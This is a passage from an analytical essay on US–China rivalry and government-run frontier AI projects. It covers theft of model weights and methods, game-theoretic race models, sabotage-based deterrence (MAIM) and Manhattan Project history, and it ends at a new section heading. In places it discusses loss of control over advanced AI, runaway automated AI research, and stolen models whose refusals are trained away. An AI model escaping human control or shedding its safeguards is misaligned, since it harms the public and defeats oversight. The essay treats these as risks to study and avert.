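# Rivalry between states and government-backed frontier AI projects: the case for them, their security and the evidence

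## What a state-backed AI project is and why rivalry might produce one

A state-backed AI project is one that a government owns, directs, largely pays for, or controls by law and contract, and that aims to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Private companies lead this work today, but some analysts expect the United States and China each to conclude that advanced AI will determine which of them is the stronger power. These analysts think both governments will then run, fund or closely supervise the work and guard it much as they guard nuclear secrets.

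The best-known statement of this expectation is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on its team for controlling superhuman AI. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though writers differ on how capable it must be. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) requires only that a system can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires human parity or better in all cognitive areas. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every domain, though politicians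 can use the word more loosely. Common Dreams noted in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that President Trump uses "Super Intelligence" simply as another name for AI.

### What there is to steal

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that a country must secure its model weights, algorithmic secrets and computing power to stay ahead in AI. A thief gains something different from each. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development.

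The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a finished model is little more than a large file of them. Whoever copies the file can run the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying for the original training. The copy also escapes the developer's safeguards, since the developer can no longer monitor its use and the new owner can train away its refusals. RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" in a 2024 report on protecting them. Weights lose value as newer models appear, except those of a model that can do AI research by itself, which is the theft that worries Aschenbrenner most. In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he imagines China stealing such a model. A country that had been far behind could then use it to develop its successors, although it would still need enough chips to run the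 model at scale.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models stronger. They sit in code, in documents and in people's heads, and some are small enough to leak in a casual conversation. In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which works out to a nearly threefold reduction each year. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models could apply a stolen insight to every model they trained from then on, though the insight alone would not give them a working model. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen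 this method before publication would have gained an improvement to each model they built afterwards.

Aschenbrenner values these secrets much more highly. He wrote in 2024 that if American labs could keep them, they might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. At a threefold gain each year, a tenfold edge is about two years of progress and a hundredfold edge about four. His estimate therefore assumes a lot, since American labs would need to be two to four years ahead in method, with no rival finding the same techniques independently. This may happen for some techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the advantage from an insight can last for years or only a few weeks.

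A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A customer with ordinary access to a model can collect its outputs, so securing the weights does not prevent distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation among the methods that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power.

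Compute, finally, means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. These are physical assets that can't be sent abroad electronically, so a state that lacks chips has to make, buy or smuggle them. A state that has them worries more about sabotage than about copying. The assets also affect one another's value. Stolen insights help most when a country has plenty of chips but weak methods. A country short of chips can do rather little with a stolen training recipe, which is part of the reasoning for American export controls on AI chips.

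### How closely a government can hold a company

The lightest form of state involvement is buying AI services. As a customer, a government can say what it wants and switch suppliers if it doesn't get it. This may understate its position in defence work, where, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the state is never one buyer among others and security-cleared contractors stand between the model makers and the agencies that use their products. As a regulator, a government can go further and require companies to report large training runs, submit models for testing or hold a licence, while the companies still decide what to build. As a security partner, it works more closely with the company. Its agencies vet staff, warn of spies, attack the company's systems to find weaknesses and help protect the data centres, and the company accepts limits on how its people work and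 travel.

Soft nationalisation occurs when a government accumulates such powers over a company without taking ownership. Officials might sit permanently in the company's offices, approve its senior appointments or decide which customers it may serve. The government might also hold a golden share, which gives it a veto without a majority stake. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports that some advocates want such vetoes when public safety is at risk, and that others want more public management of computing capacity, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power agency.

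The form with the most state involvement is the centralised project, a single programme that absorbs a country's frontier development. Ownership is a poor guide to how close a country is to having one. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud providers, AI labs and the state, with the labs agreeing to merge more or less voluntarily. He allows that researchers might become government employees but does not predict it. Either arrangement, he remarks, would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies make components for American nuclear weapons but the government never lets them hold a finished one.

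This description is so loose that the forecast is hard to refute, because enough contracts could count as "some form" of project. But the chapter also includes predictions that anyone can check: the leading labs merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. A government that only buys and tests models has not done what Aschenbrenner predicted.

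### The argument, link by link

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive: the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it. His case runs through five links.

1. Advanced AI decides power between states.
2. Rival states therefore race to build it.
3. Private companies cannot keep its secrets from a determined state.
4. Governments therefore take over its development or control it closely.
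5. Doing so preserves a lead, which the leader can spend on safety.

The timetable is a June 2024 forecast that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the project will be under way by 2028 at the latest, and superintelligence will exist by 2030. In August 2024, Kannegieter objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A later timetable would not by itself invalidate any step in the argument.

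The argument depends most on the claim about power. That claim starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes able to do AI research, many copies work on the next system day and night, and each advance speeds up the next. In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner supposes that the same automated labour then goes into weapons research and produces a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth twenty or thirty years of ordinary development. He illustrates such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a 100-hour ground war. Strategists call a lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals a decisive strategic advantage.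 Aschenbrenner thinks it would hold even against nuclear powers, because better sensors might find their submarines and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological gap does once troops have the weapons, but it is not evidence that AI would open the gap so quickly, and Iraq had no nuclear deterrent. Barnett and Scher take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but they list several ways the advantage could fail to appear: automated research might bring diminishing returns, a rival might sabotage the programme or go to war first, or the attacker might still be unable to prevent nuclear retaliation. Nobody can yet observe how large the advantage would be. Researchers can use formal models to work out how states would behave if it were that large, and wargames to see what players do when they believe it is, but the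 size of the advantage is an assumption in both.

If leaders do believe it, racing looks sensible, and Aschenbrenner thinks China can race. He argued in 2024 that Chinese factories could already make adequate AI chips, and that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States possessed and could steal the methods it lacked. He thinks treaties are unlikely to work. He says arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would have gained little. With AI, he argues, a few months of secret work might win everything, so each side would fear that the other had already started.

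A national AI project may intensify the rivalry used to justify it. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. A national AI project could well have this effect, because other states may fear that its owner will use advanced AI against their security, sovereignty and prosperity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats this danger as the most important objection to national projects. It proposes an American-led partnership with allies, which would guard its secrets less well than a national project but better than a company. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he describes and is too pessimistic about cooperation. It draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security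 threat partly because influential people present it as one. Both sides could be partly right. The answer depends on whether Beijing was racing before Washington organised for a race. The two governments' conduct is better evidence of that than any theory, and earlier arms races can show how often such fears were exaggerated.

The claim that companies cannot keep secrets from states is the most practical of the five, and Aschenbrenner calls security almost a sufficient reason by itself for a government project. He cites one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal AGI weights after a private crash programme if it made the theft its first priority, and that only something close to a government project would cut the odds to below 10%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who grade defences on a five-step scale, conclude that companies can manage the lower steps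 with ordinary good practice but might need government help with some measures at the top two, which is much less than a government takeover. Some of Aschenbrenner's own examples also count against his case. Trading firms manage to protect secrets that could be told in an hour's conversation, and his list of great espionage feats includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. Engineering studies and the record of actual thefts can test the claim fairly directly.

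Aschenbrenner gives two more reasons why governments would take control of AI projects rather than only help secure them. He argues that no democracy would leave the most powerful weapons under the sole command of a chief executive, and that no regulator could keep up with an intelligence explosion, when someone might have to decide within days, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run. He thinks a shock would trigger the takeover, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems by itself or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed the pandemic and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. The comparison supports his view that governments act late and then fast, but Congress was spending money, which is a smaller step than taking control of an industry.

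His other comparison, which others have taken up, is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* states a broader historical rule, that every technology with civilian and military uses that materially changed state power came under government authority in its national security applications. The restriction to national security applications limits this claim a great deal. The rule fits both nuclear weapons and telephone networks, which are at opposite ends of the scale of state involvement. Private firms built the telephone networks, and governments later regulated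 them and required them to grant access.

A government might also take control of AI for reasons that have little to do with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because he thinks the technology is too dangerous to leave with oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and attributes support for it to concerns about safety, security, job protection and the sharing of wealth. A government takeover would therefore confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction without confirming his explanation. Precedents, budgets and the stated reasons for official decisions help to test that explanation separately.

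The last link in the argument is the hope that a country with a secure lead would have time to be careful. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month pause in the middle of the intelligence explosion for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Such a pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but a country only two months ahead would fall behind if it took one. The reasoning is sound if the leader knows how large its lead is, stops rivals from stealing it, and actually chooses to slow down in the middle of a contest it has told itself it must win.

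Barnett and Scher doubt that a national project would behave this way. They rate its risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. But they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over the AI as high, because a programme that exists to win a race leaves little time for caution. These ratings are their own judgements, and both would prefer a halt. Aschenbrenner also has doubts. He thinks a national project is inevitable but not certain to be good, and he defends it mainly as better than leaving superintelligence to startups. Models of how leaders and laggards balance speed and caution are relevant to that comparison, as are wargames and studies of how single programmes and competing firms handle dangerous work.

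## Models of a race between states, and the threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner hopes that a country with a secure lead would use it to work on safety. A similar idea appears in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which can be companies or countries, racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

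### How a race erodes caution

Each of the n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins the race and builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions don't make it any safer. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to recklessness, and the less often a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

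A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who builds the AI. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut raises the chance of disaster in each of those wins by ε. The gain and the loss balance when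 s = µ/(en). If that fraction is more than 1, teams choose full safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams cause one 80% of the time. If two teams have only half that enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

More surprisingly, the teams become more dangerous when they know more. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weak teams skimp on safety because they can't win otherwise. If every capability is public, the risk depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can catch the leader only by taking Δ less safety than the leader does, and this is worthwhile only if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its level at Δ/e. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any capability,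 even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. But when enmity is below 1 and capability counts for little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

The formula Δ/e expresses in simple form Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows caution. At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.6 adopts a safety level of 0.6. If a thief passes its methods to the runner-up and the gap shrinks to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. Theft would then make the leader more reckless, which is a reason to guard secrets whoever one hopes will win. But the leader in the model has no other use for its lead, because it gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin, whereas a real government might well want both.

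The model gives weaker support to secrecy about progress. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep what they know secret when enmity is high, but warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. In their model, a team that cannot see a rival plans for an average one. Governments may instead assume the worst, as American scientists did in the wartime race with Germany.

Adding teams always raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability and when every team knows them all. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can slightly lower it. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to come first. Armstrong and colleagues mostly favour mergers, but whether this supports a centralised project depends on how centralising affects enmity. In the simplest case,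 the risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so merging six companies into two national projects would leave the risk unchanged if enmity rose from 0.3 to 0.9. A joint project between the rivals would lower both enmity and the number of teams.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when a state does better by racing. Two states each choose caution or racing. Like the teams above, each values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A win is safe 95% of the time if the winner was cautious and 70% of the time if it raced.

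At e = 0.5, each of two cautious states gets 0.5 × 0.95 from its own wins and half that amount from its rival's, for a total of 0.7125. A lone racer gets 0.9 × 0.7 from its own wins and 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 from its rival's, for a total of 0.6775. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| A state's own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff at e = 0.5 | Payoff at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 0.7125 | 0.475 |
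| Racing | Caution | 0.6775 | 0.63 |
| Racing | Racing | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Caution | Racing | 0.41 | 0.095 |

At an enmity of e = 0.5, a state does best by copying its rival. Mutual caution is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but mutual racing is also stable because a state that is cautious while its rival races does worst of all. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. At e = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual caution to mutual racing. The change from one game to the other happens at an enmity of about 0.59.

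A trust dilemma is easier to escape, but doing so still takes a good deal of trust. At e = 0.5, a state should choose caution only if it is at least 77% confident that its rival will do the same. The type of game can also depend on a difference in safety too small for anyone to estimate for a future AI project. If a racer's win is safe 74% of the time instead of 70%, and nothing else changes, racing alone is slightly better for a state than mutual caution, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

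### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, which advocates of a race have mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. They reason from two premises of the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive, since a government that saw no danger would have no reason to race.

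On those premises, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project could finish. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the attack limited. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. The first is that its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race. The second is that the United States hides its progress, which they think is very unlikely to work for a project that needs so much power, construction and staff. The third is that China holds off because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

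If China can steal the project's results, it can keep pace, and the United States has paid for both programmes. Security good enough to prevent the theft would give China more reason to attack.

A project that survived all this could still lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that the conditions that would justify a race make it more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because other states would have time to catch up or intervene if AI improved slowly. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop ways to control a system that could defeat any army. Even if the project kept control, the company, official or agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and could end the liberal democracy that the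 race was meant to protect from China.

The argument is good against anyone who accepts both premises without reservation, but a defender of racing can dispute it at several points.

The most promising assumption to challenge is the one about what governments understand. Katzke and Futerman write as if a rival either grasps the stakes or does not. But a government could believe in superintelligence enough to spend heavily on it and not enough to bomb a nuclear power. If Chinese leaders thought this way, an American project would face a competitor but probably not a war. A defender of the project would be betting that they kept thinking this way, and Aschenbrenner himself expects governments to grasp the stakes abruptly.

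A country could also aim for less than a decisive advantage, seeking a large and lasting lead in AI for its economy and armed forces without expecting to dominate other countries. Katzke and Futerman allow for this, and say that general technological competition need not include a race to superintelligence. The position is reasonable, but if losing is bearable, emergency powers and rushed safety work are much harder to justify.

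A defender can also claim that the risk of losing control is small. The size of that risk matters because Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, equal to human extinction. That assumption corresponds to e = 1, where racing is the better choice in the invented example. For mutual caution to be stable at that level of enmity, at least 47% of a lone racer's wins would have to end in war, loss of control or tyranny. Katzke and Futerman, however, write that a "non-negligible" probability of such outcomes is enough to make both governments prefer restraint.

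They can reply that by restraint they mean not building superintelligence, rather than building it carefully. If nobody builds it, neither state runs a 50% risk of losing to the other. If one state then broke the agreement, was certain to win, and had a 70% chance of a safe result, it would gain only if it valued the present state of affairs at less than 0.7. So their conclusion depends partly on how content both governments are with the existing balance of power, and it may not hold for a state that believes it is in decline.

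The last premise in dispute is that each side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both cooperate, 1 for each if both defect, and 2 for a lone defector and 0 for its rival. With those figures, a state needs only about 11% confidence in its rival to cooperate, so even poor verification would be enough. In the invented example it needed 77%. They note that arms control agreements often fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. They expect superintelligence to be an easier case than most military AI, because the largest data centres are visible from outside and a superintelligence project would be distinct from ordinary civilian work. The second reason is doubtful, because companies train frontier models as commercial products in those same data centres, and an inspector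 could not tell from the buildings what the next training run was for. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion and put more weight on doubts that winning the race would bring dominance. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that races alone gets 4, two states that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not achieve dominance. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might not help it either, since a state has an advantage only if it still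 controls its AI, and very rapid progress makes losing control more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of these numbers matters. That order is a problem for them, because racing alone and mutual restraint now both have a payoff of 3. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race, since racing is no worse if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't. They need mutual restraint to have a strictly higher payoff than racing alone, so they add the benefits of cooperation and argue that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. They take no stand on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. In July 2025 they saw no such race under way and warned that believing in one could create it.

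Both papers show that a slight change in payoffs can make racing either compulsory or foolish. They can't show which payoffs the United States and China face. Finding out would require measuring how much each government fears the other's success, how much speed a developer gains by skimping on safety, how often the result would be a disaster, and how large the winner's advantage would be. Each government's fear depends on what a few leaders believe and can change with an election, while the winner's advantage depends on a technology that does not exist yet. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the building and have their own reasons to hurry.

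### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman see the likelihood that a rival would attack an AI project as a reason not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on the same threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They call the policy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, no state tries to reach superintelligence first and dominate the rest, because each expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

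Barnett and Scher think such a standoff may arise by default. They describe sabotage that could begin with cyberattacks and tampering with models, then escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Each side would need to be able to see what the other was doing and stop it. A state might threaten sabotage because it feared that its rival would dominate it or lose control of the AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the policy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They most want to deter what they call intelligence recursion, which is AI research and development that runs with no human researchers, the process behind Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. They want states to tell each other in advance what they would treat as a threat, to begin with mild sabotage if a rival ignores the warning, and to build up inspections over time. They think the threat of sabotage is believable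 because AI projects are exposed. Frontier data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to bury easily, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and as of 2025 security at most laboratories was, in their view, remarkably lax.

It is not always clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates it as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also test it as a forecast, and find that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible in time to respond, and the victim knows who launched it and can be fairly sure of hitting back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any of this holds for AI.

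Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM should not be compared with nuclear deterrence, and on some points they are right. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, so the victim must survive the attack and know who was responsible. MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, which requires neither, so sabotage can deter even if nobody ever finds out who did it. They instead compare MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But that comparison also has a problem, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

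The objection about detection is harder to dismiss. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and that even an open project may not reveal how capable its AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that states could add measures such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspection of data centres. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to show that MAIM would work. A data centre where AIs do AI research looks the same from the air as one where they answer customers' questions, so a state watching for intelligence recursion would need spies or inspectors inside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anybody builds an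 AI smarter than people.

Critics also doubt that states can draw a clear line. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state reaches its goal through steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja offer full automation of AI research as the line. They add that a threat can work without a precise one, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. But everyone would notice the single act of taking down a power grid, whereas developers could hand over their research to AI gradually, with people still nominally in charge. If the last stage were fast, there might be no time to react. The critic David Abecassis suggested that it could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years. If Abecassis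 is right, Hendrycks and Khoja would move the line earlier, where the activity is easier to mistake for normal business.

Even a state that saw the danger in time might not dare to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh possible American domination later against possible nuclear war now, and it might prefer to wait. The cyberattack might also fail, or delay the project by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed steps and constant communication make a panicked attack less likely. That is plausible if both governments accept the steps beforehand, but if only one does, the other may mistake its rival's first mild act of sabotage for the start of a war.

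Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different doubt in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which is that the threat may be too weak to stop anyone. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in or is sabotaged after refusing, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if a determined rival pressed on, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This defends MAIM as a way to slow a race, which is less than its name implies. The threat would probably deter best if a state that held back also got something in return, such as a believable assurance that the other side had stopped too.

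Any delay might be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that better methods and chips reduce the number of machines needed for a given result. As that continues, a developer could eventually train a dangerous model without needing a giant data centre that others could threaten.

### Security and sabotage pull in opposite directions

MAIM is at odds with the closely guarded national project that Aschenbrenner wants, because it requires the United States to leave its AI development open enough for China to watch and disrupt. Many of the measures that keep out thieves, such as isolated networks, vetted staff, guarded buildings and constant monitoring, also keep out saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

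Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-defended project might use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software until cyberattacks no longer worked, while better surveillance might catch human saboteurs. Without these milder forms of sabotage, a rival could threaten the project only with missiles. If the project had begun to hide its work, a frightened government could destroy an ordinary data centre by mistake and start a nuclear crisis. The transition may be even more dangerous, because a rival that saw the defences going up would know that it was about to lose its milder options.

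Weak security could make sabotage less likely. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that stealing a leader's weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. If China expected to steal each American model, it would have little reason to bomb the site where the model was made. But criminals and governments with fewer scruples about using the models might steal them too, and every copy would be another system that somebody might lose control of.

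A project could partly avoid this problem by guarding its weights and methods closely while letting a rival verify how many chips it has, where they are and roughly what they are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja favour something like this in the long run. It would take careful design, because an inspector who can confirm that no AI is running the research has probably learned a good deal about how the research works. The project would also have to leave its buildings exposed, and no government has an obvious reason to do that first. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening its buildings as a sign of belligerent intentions, but it can also be a sensible precaution against terrorists or the AI itself, and a rival could not easily tell which motive was behind it.

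Some analysts would rather make losing a race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War, when changes in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking and American progress can continue. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Other RAND researchers argue that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner later if they manage the technology's risks better. Writers in Lawfare reject the idea of a race altogether, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line.

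In terms of the invented example, resilience lowers e. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to gamble on winning, and mutual caution becomes stable once e falls below about 0.59. But no rival can threaten a data centre built to survive an attack, so a government that followed Frelinger and Mueller's advice would remove part of what MAIM relies on. Until its rival also felt safe, the rival might see only a hardened American project that it could no longer stop.

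## The Manhattan Project as evidence

The Manhattan Project shows what a frightened government actually did, which a theoretical model cannot, and people who argue about state AI projects usually turn to it first. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts in her critique of nuclear analogies. The original project bears on most of Aschenbrenner's argument because fear of a rival started it, the state took control of a new science, and the United States was then the only country with the bomb for four years.

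### A race against a rival that had stopped

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them. The physicist Leo Szilard had written the letter and thought it would get more attention with Einstein's name on it. According to Gibbons, Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret.

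The fear was reasonable at the time. HistoryNet points out that the Germans had started uranium research two years before the Americans. The Germans also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in reactors, after an Allied raid damaged it.

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own, which helped him argue for the bigger effort he already wanted. In the same month, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years,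 too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Germany therefore stopped competing to build a bomb at about the time the United States began its full-scale effort.

The Americans took more than two years to find out that German work on an atomic bomb was going nowhere. British intelligence, which had better sources inside Germany, had concluded this by the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't treat the conclusion as final while other explanations remained possible. It is hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist, and Groves thought it would be too dangerous to be wrong.

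Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe and seized German laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 they reached the university at Strasbourg, where papers showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in its research on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, as noting that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

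Work on the bomb did not slow down, because its purpose had already begun to change. In 1943 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would be different if they meant to use the bomb on Japan. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, as the reason for the work already done. The project now had enormous factories, and what they produced could be used in the war against Japan. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany was out of the race. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender.

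This history supports Aschenbrenner's prediction more than his justification. Fear of Germany was enough to produce a state project, even though Germany was not racing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that the American sprint did not deter Hitler and only made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. That was harder to know in 1942, when wrongly assuming that Germany was not racing might have left Hitler with the only bomb. Continuing the project after Strasbourg is harder to excuse. Nobody had settled beforehand what to do if Germany dropped out, and by then many people had other reasons to finish the job.

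### An army project that companies ran

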